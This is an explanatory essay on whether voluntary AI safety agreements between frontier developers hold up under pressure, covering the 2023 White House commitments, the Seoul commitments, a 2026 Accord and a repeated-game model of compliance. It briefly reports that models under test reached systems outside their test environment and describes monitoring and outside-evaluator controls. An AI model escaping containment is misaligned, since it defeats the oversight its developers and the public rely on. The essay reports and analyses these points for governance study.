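# Do voluntary AI safety agreements between companies survive public and political pressure?

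## The agreements, and what it means for one to last

A voluntary AI safety agreement is a safety promise that several companies make together, or in the same document, and that no law obliges them to keep. Most frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time, have signed at least one since 2023. The promises cover how a company tests a model before release, how it protects the model from theft, what it tells outsiders about the risks and, in one case, when it would decline to build the model. Governments have hosted the signings, but no court can enforce the agreements, so they work only as long as the signatories want them to. Press criticism, political attack, legal challenge and public hostility can all change what the signatories want.

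The main agreements are the eight commitments companies made to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 (the Accord).

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first round of voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, with seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the companies that signed later: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

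The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) range from fairly concrete to very loose. Among the concrete ones, signatories promised red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability, bias, and whether a model can copy itself. The companies also promised to restrict access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that a thief would need to run it), to reward outsiders who report flaws, to develop watermarks or similar marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model. The loose commitments include prioritising research on societal risks and building AI that helps with problems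 such as cancer and climate change, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

The remaining commitment was to "work toward" sharing information about risks, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. Within days Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for shared safety practice. Amazon and Meta joined later.

Nobody checks whether the companies comply, and a company that breaks a commitment faces no consequence except embarrassment if someone finds out. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) reported on the first day that some commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues call the lack of a monitor a key design flaw. To score the companies, they first had to turn the text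 into 30 yes-or-no tests, because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. They could use only what the companies had chosen to publish, and the average score was 53%.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". The companies stated that they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the text does not specify which government's regulations would count. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, though California and New York have passed laws on frontier safety and the EU has a Code of Practice. Biden's executive order on AI, which built on the commitments, is no longer in force, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody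 cancelled the commitments themselves.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the next agreement at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. It also had 16 first signatories, but from more countries. Nine had already signed the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site and not a strong source, lists 20 signatories in total, including Nvidia.

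AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories repeated most of the White House list in a single paragraph and then added new commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, explaining how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The framework was to include thresholds, which are levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it had adequately reduced them, with examples and an explanation of how it had chosen them. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard could achieve that, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

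That last clause is the most demanding in the three agreements. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, singled it out for praise in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would have to accompany it. His caveat looks right, because each company applies the clause to itself. The company sets the limit (with advice from its home government "as appropriate"), measures how close its model has come to it, and decides whether its own safeguards suffice. It promises to be open about all this, except where openness would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It also promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to check that it is keeping to its framework. Read literally, a company could keep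 that promise by saying that no outsiders are involved, and there is no penalty for breaking the other promises.

China has its own joint agreement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess safety before release and to keep testing afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

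### The Accord of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the worry had become less hypothetical, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. In the first week of August the White House called in the leading companies to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the rulebook private. The Accord followed eight weeks later and, unlike the rulebook, is public.

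The accord seems to have been an industry idea. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with it after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text. President Donald Trump signed it at a White House lunch on 29 September with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

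The body of the Accord fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
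2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that repairs happen.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

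The Accord is a real advance in outside checking. In 2023 the companies invited outsiders to attack their models; here they invite an outsider to judge whether each company's safeguards work. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard points out, so each company can pick its own. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires reporting to the government or the public. Nor do they include anything like the Seoul promise to stop. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the September text had no timeline or penalties to bind the companies further.

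Several executives came to the lunch but did not sign. Hindustan Times names Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft are the notable non-signers, because both were among the first signatories in 2023 and again in Seoul.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
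| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | July 2023 | first signatories | signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | July 2023 | first signatories | attended, did not sign |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | listed later | signed |
| xAI | no | first signatory | signed |

Two months later, on 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met the signatories and they settled on dates, according to the White House's account, carried by CNA (2026). (CNA lists SpaceX where the September reports have xAI; Musk heads both.) By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord. They "agreed" to the team and the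 auditor and "committed" to the standards, so the wording is weakest for the only step in which somebody reviews whether a company has kept its word.

It is also unclear whether the task force would independently check the companies. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from iDNES.cz, identifies it as the unit under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that Trump announced in October to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in AI. That job differs from auditing the companies responsible for the lead. In early December none of the deadlines had arrived, so the Accord had not yet faced its own first test.

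### Joint promises and other promises

A safety framework is a company's own policy, though it is easy to confuse with a joint agreement, partly because the Seoul commitments tied the two together. OpenAI had adopted its version, the Preparedness Framework, the year before Seoul. In Seoul, the companies jointly promised to have a framework and to put certain things in it, but each company's thresholds and safeguards are its own. A company can therefore rewrite its framework, even drastically, without changing what it signed with the others. The Seoul text expressly allows such changes (approaches "may evolve"), provided that the company explains them in public.

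Companies also make similar statements separately. In the same week of September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each supported pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development so that safety work can catch up. Their statements did not amount to an agreement, because there is no shared text to hold either leader to, and either can change course without withdrawing from anything.

### Durability and the ways it fails

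An agreement is durable here if it still changes what its signatories do after they have come under pressure. Whether the text still exists is a separate and much easier question. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would have done had it never signed. The 2023 text describes robust red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". If that is true, companies would do a good deal of it anyway, so their red-teaming is weak evidence that the agreement has any effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they changed their behaviour, but the 2023 signatories had no duty to do so.

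Exit, a signatory's open withdrawal, is the most visible way for an agreement to fail. Neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul text contains a procedure for leaving, so a company would announce its withdrawal. A company that declines to join, as Amazon and Microsoft did with the Accord, has not exited.

Non-compliance is less visible, since the company remains a signatory but does not do what it agreed to do. In an early case, before Seoul, four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Voluntary measures allow several kinds of non-compliance. Wang and colleagues mention companies that claim to take part but implement nothing, companies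 that implement only some of the measures, and companies that act in ways no outsider can verify.

Dilution is a change of wording that reduces what the signatories must do. Not every change does this. In July 2023, the commitments that mention particular models covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so they would hardly have applied to a company that trailed the leaders. When the second group signed in September, the White House redefined the scope as models more powerful than the company's own best. If "current" means current at the time of release, the new wording covers everything the old one did and more. Identifying dilution therefore requires comparing what the two versions require in practice.

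An agreement can also survive only on paper. In that case, no signatory has left and the wording is unchanged, but no company consults the text when making decisions. The 2023 commitments are the most likely example, since the administration that collected them has left office and nobody monitors them. Whether they have reached that state depends on how the companies behave.

The number of companies that leave an agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether it has lasted. Leaving attracts press coverage, but staying and ignoring the commitments has no consequences, at least where no one monitors compliance or penalizes breaches. Companies that ignore their commitments can thus remain signatories alongside those that keep them.

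Staying in an agreement can be weak evidence that a signatory honours it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 200 signatories honour an agreement and 100 ignore it, and that everyone who honours it stays. If ignoring it has no consequences, perhaps only five of those who ignore it leave, and the share of members honouring it rises from 50% to 51%. Now suppose instead that members must admit an auditor who can impose fines, and that 70 of those who ignore the agreement leave as a result. The share would then be 77%. The 70 exits would look far worse in the press, but membership would be much better evidence of good conduct.

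The December deadlines make staying in the Accord slightly more demanding. A signatory that would prefer to ignore the Accord now has to hire an auditor, miss a public deadline, or leave.

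## Why companies keep or drop a promise they share with rivals

Safety work takes time, so a frontier developer that skips some of it can release a model sooner than a rival that doesn't. If every company skips it, none gains much of a lead and they all sell riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which the companies would all do better if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They point out that some problems of this kind are good for the public. In a price war, every company would like the price cuts to stop, but customers gain because they continue. When companies race to cut safety, people outside the companies lose as well.

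Askell and colleagues use a table of payoffs for two companies, each of which either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defects. Five things make a company more willing to cooperate: confidence that the other will too, a large benefit when both do, a small loss if only it does, a small gain from defecting while its rival cooperates, and a large loss if both defect. A close race makes cooperation harder, because a small lead gained by cutting corners is then worth more, and each company knows that the other is tempted. Askell and colleagues assume that being first is worth a fair amount, but concede that this may be false for AI. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they don't believe, so that they can study the worst case.

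The table covers a single decision. Signatories face a similar decision with every new model, and Askell and colleagues expect this repetition to help companies keep the promise, because a company that cheats today will face its rivals' response later. The standard repeated version of the game shows how much the repetition helps.

### The promise as a repeated game

Divide time into periods, perhaps one for each generation of models. A company receives:

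- R in every period in which all the signatories keep the promise
- T, which is more than R, in the one period in which it alone breaks the promise
- P, which is less than R, in every period after that, because the others stop keeping the promise too

The company also weights the next period's payoff by d, a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a payoff next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now. A company that may run out of money before its next model would have a much lower d.

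Keeping the promise for good is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth T now and P in every later period, or T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − dT + dP, and rearranging gives the condition

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a company gets 10 in the period when it breaks the promise while its rivals keep it (T), 7 in each period when everyone keeps it (R), and 4 in each period after the promise collapses (P). Breaking the promise gains the company 3 now and loses it 3 in every later period. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it when d, the weight the company gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least 3/6, or 0.5. At 0.5, both choices are worth 14. At 0.4, keeping the promise is worth about 11.7 and breaking it about 12.7, so the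 company breaks it.

Outside pressure changes the payoffs, and with them the lowest d at which a company keeps its word:

| Situation | R | T | P | Lowest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Political attack on loyal signatories | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Loss of reputation for breaking the promise | 7 | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Both | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Regulation likely if the agreement collapses | 7 | 10 | 2 | 0.38 |

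In the second row, politicians attack companies for belonging to the agreement, which lowers the payoff of each company that keeps the promise by 1 per period. A company avoids this loss by breaking the promise, so T and P don't change and the bar rises to 0.67. In the third row, a company that breaks the promise takes a one-time reputational loss of 2, and the bar falls to 0.25. When both pressures apply, the bar returns to 0.5.

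In this model, public hostility matters to an agreement only to the extent that it affects companies that keep the promise differently from those that don't. If hostility makes every AI company lose 1 per period whether or not it keeps its promises, then R, T and P all fall by 1 and the condition is still d ≥ 0.5.

Companies may also doubt that the agreement will last, and if that doubt is widespread, it can be enough to end the agreement. Suppose the agreement survives to the next period only with probability q, perhaps because a new administration might end it, and that everyone gets P if it ends. Then d × q replaces d in the condition. In the first row of the table, a company with a d of 0.6 would keep the promise if it were sure the agreement would last. If it thinks the agreement has an 80% chance of surviving each period, d × q is 0.48, and it breaks the promise.

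Fast technical progress has a similar effect. Askell and colleagues note that if AI develops very rapidly, the race may resemble a single game more than a repeated one, which weakens the reasons to cooperate. A company that expects the next model to settle the race has little to fear from later retaliation. But a company that expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster should assign a very low value to P. With P at −5, the bar drops to 0.2. Which effect is stronger depends on what a company believes about the risks, and companies disagree about those.

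All of these numbers are illustrative. They show the direction in which a pressure pushes, and the real payoffs could be very different.

The model also assumes that rivals see a breach at once. If they take n periods to notice, the company that cheats collects T for n periods and the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs, a delay of two periods raises the minimum d from 0.5 to about 0.71, and a delay of four raises it to about 0.84. This is probably the best argument for outside inspection, since an inspector who finds breaches sooner makes the promise easier to keep, even without the power to punish anyone.

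The model also treats all companies as equal, although a leader and a laggard gain different amounts from cutting corners. It has no new entrants, though a company that never signed can take customers from the signatories without breaking any promise. Finally, it assumes that one breach ends cooperation, but companies would be unlikely to abandon all their testing because a competitor skipped a report. Askell and colleagues acknowledge related limits in their own analysis: companies cooperate by degrees, they may underinvest in safety unintentionally, and an unclear agreement may leave no definite line between keeping and breaking it.

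### When the threat of regulation fades

Some companies may sign a voluntary agreement to head off a law. Askell and colleagues cite research on other industries, where companies sometimes regulate themselves for this reason. In the model, the threat of a law lowers P, the payoff if the agreement collapses, because the companies would then face regulation they dislike as well as a race. Lowering P from 4 to 2 lowers the bar to about 0.38.

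The effect lasts only while the companies expect a law. After that, P goes back to 4 and the bar to 0.5. A company with a d of 0.45 would therefore sign while legislators seemed likely to act and stop complying when they lost interest, even if nobody had attacked or changed the agreement. The White House commitments of 2023 look vulnerable to this, because the government presented them as a bridge to regulation and Congress never passed a comprehensive law. The history fits the model, but that does not show why any particular company signed or what it did later.

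The threat of regulation also works only on companies that fear it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for binding rules on frontier developers. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that the White House's David Sacks attacked this position as regulatory capture. Whatever its motive, a company in Anthropic's position might rather have a law that binds its rivals than a voluntary agreement they can ignore, and so would not see regulation as a punishment if the agreement collapsed.

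### Six promises and their conditions

If the model is roughly right, companies should be reluctant to slow down alone, more willing to promise to slow down together, and quicker to match a rival's promise when doing so requires little sacrifice. Frontier developers made enough promises in 2026 to test this roughly. The table shows the status of those promises in early December.

| Promise | Conditional on rivals? | Matched by rivals? | Carried out? |
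|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards fall short (2023) | No | Similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Removed in February 2026 |
| Support for tools to slow the whole frontier (staff letter, July) | Yes | Staff of rival companies signed together | Asks no company to slow yet |
| Common limits on the pace of progress (Amodei, September) | Yes | General support only | No joint limit |
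| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic (September) | No | OpenAI, the same day | Mostly, with one evaluator |
| Outside evaluators inside OpenAI (September) | No, but made in reply to Anthropic | Already promised by Anthropic | In part |
| Anthropic's training delay (November) | No | No matching delay in OpenAI's reply | Under way, by Anthropic's account |

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes as the first safety framework of its kind. The policy committed the company to holding back any model that tests showed was too dangerous until it had adequate safeguards, whatever competitors were doing. In 2024 Amodei told TIME for *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* that he hoped the policy would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually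 inspire binding regulation. The first part worked, at least on paper, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies of their own.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The model would predict something like this. A company that pauses while its rivals carry on takes a loss, and if nobody follows, it gets nothing in return later. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so Anthropic kept the promise for that situation, which is likely to be rare. Amodei himself estimates that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

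In May 2025, Obsolete had already criticised Anthropic over a smaller change. The policy sorts safeguards into numbered levels, and in 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level by the time one of its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, its policy contained general capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed tests for warning signs that the original promise included. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company's main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny, and that question applies even more to the 2026 change.

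If Anthropic would in fact have kept training with a rival close behind, its old promise misled anyone who relied on it, and the new one is more accurate. But other companies have lost a reason to match Anthropic's promise, because Anthropic now says it will keep going if they do.

### "I will if you will"

From June 2026 the companies' staff and executives turned to promises that would bind everyone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind signed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

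The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. Their reason for not going first is the one in the model, the "intense competitive pressure" (quoted by Axios) that no company can ignore on its own.

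OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in 2018. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Askell and colleagues cite this as an attempt to avoid a harmful race. The promise leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious enough.

A conditional promise protects a company from having to slow down alone, but the company may also never have to slow down at all. "I will if you will" is a reasonable offer from a company that cannot risk going first, and if every company makes the same offer, they can all act on it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* therefore seems too quick to call Anthropic's June position a pledge "that never has to be kept" on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse. But someone has to verify that every company has made the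 promise and is keeping it. The July signatories were asking for the tools to do this, so their letter supports the idea that companies want to cooperate, but it also shows how far they were from being able to.

Amodei tried to supply part of the answer in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access like an employee's, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally.
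2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step was binding. Amodei made it the foundation for the others because it would let companies verify one another's promises to slow down, which in the model means they notice breaches sooner. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

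Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow down, while President Trump and Beijing both rejected a slowdown. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

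So the leaders matched the step that a company can take without falling behind its rivals, and agreed only in general terms with the more demanding second step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as having written that companies should voluntarily set standards together while they waited for laws. The Accord, signed later that month, provides for shared standards but does not limit the pace of development.

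### What the evaluators got

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to its internal systems. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and system access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what they cover.

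These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic also gives its other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

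In the following weeks, METR published a finding that could be bad publicity for Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. This suggests that outsiders can learn something about the pace of development that competitors would want to know. But one published finding doesn't establish that evaluators are independent, and the companies still choose their own.

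OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives Apollo's terms. A team of six works inside OpenAI for four months and publishes two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

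In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), researchers said that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

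The criticism is right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to colleagues on a list would not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. OpenAI may still have met its obligation under the Accord, which doesn't define the auditor's access. OpenAI's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, ties the programme to the Accord. Zvi notes that the post doesn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and he worries that the company is retreating to the weaker promise. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

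Rivals therefore matched the wording of the promise quickly but its substance less well. Amodei calls the spread of good practice from one company to others a "race to the top". He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the model, this is a reputational reward for keeping promises. Zvi doubts some of the evidence, since people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. A company can also collect most of the reward with a weaker evaluator programme, because recruits can easily see whether a programme exists but would have to read the access terms to know how strong it is.

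### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how closely it behaves in line with human values and intentions. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying Anthropic "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" by January. Neither the delay nor any extension depends on what rivals do.

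To support the promise, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some of the lost time, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

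If Amodei's estimates are right, a six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead over a rival three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, who are six to 12 months behind. Anthropic seems to have accepted a larger loss earlier in the year. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months.

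Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or decides when the security work is good enough. The company had also told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by "more than a month". It then presented the delay as safety leadership 11 days after its shares began trading. However, a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is more likely to be real. As an outside check, METR's team may be able to see when training begins, depending on how its access works in practice.

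Investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. However, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last of them ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. The piece is hostile and the site is partisan, so the details deserve some caution. The releases came before Anthropic's announcement and cannot have been a response to it, but they show what a company gives up by waiting.

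Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. The delay affects a future model. The company is restricting current models more narrowly, by holding back some newer ones from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

OpenAI responded within hours of the announcement. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving that they have dealt with the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next. They also wanted the whole industry to adopt common guidelines, UA.News reports, because otherwise a careful company would lose to a careless one. They did not offer a delay to match Anthropic's.

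OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for rivals in other circumstances. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach in July forced the company to pause training, and in September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Those decisions can be explained without the repeated game, because when a company's model breaks into other people's systems, carrying on hurts that company whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the repeated-game model because no incident preceded it, but the company chose how long the delay would last and kept its current products on sale. It has not yet had to decide whether to extend the delay while a rival overtakes it.

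## How far the promises have been kept, and how they are rewritten

Outsiders can now check whether companies have kept the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, but the promises of autumn 2026 are too new to have much of a record.

### Evidence for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues based their 30 yes-or-no tests on phrases from the commitments. The loose commitment on societal risks, for example, became four tests, which check whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press coverage. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed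 the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM came next with 53%, which was also the average. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The researchers gave a company a zero on a test whenever they found no public document that was good enough. A company with a zero may have broken its promise, or kept it without publishing enough to show that it had. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did.

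This matters most for the security of model weights, where the companies did worst. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% in one place, but 11 zeros and a top score of two out of three can't average more than 21%.) Companies have a reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three security measures in the test, so the others could probably have published something without much risk. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, so a commitment to protect unreleased weights was never very relevant to them.

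High scores can be misleading too. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies passed without doing anything because they made no models that produce sound or images. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other behaviour worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

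All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which any company selling a model would want to do anyway. Far fewer met the commitments they had less commercial reason to keep. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed their models for every risk on the White House list. The scores are roughly what one would expect if companies mostly did what already suited them, but they would also fit if the agreement influenced the two most safety-minded companies and few others.

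The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments, so membership may help. But its members are also among the biggest developers and have more to publish. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose practices already matched the commitments.

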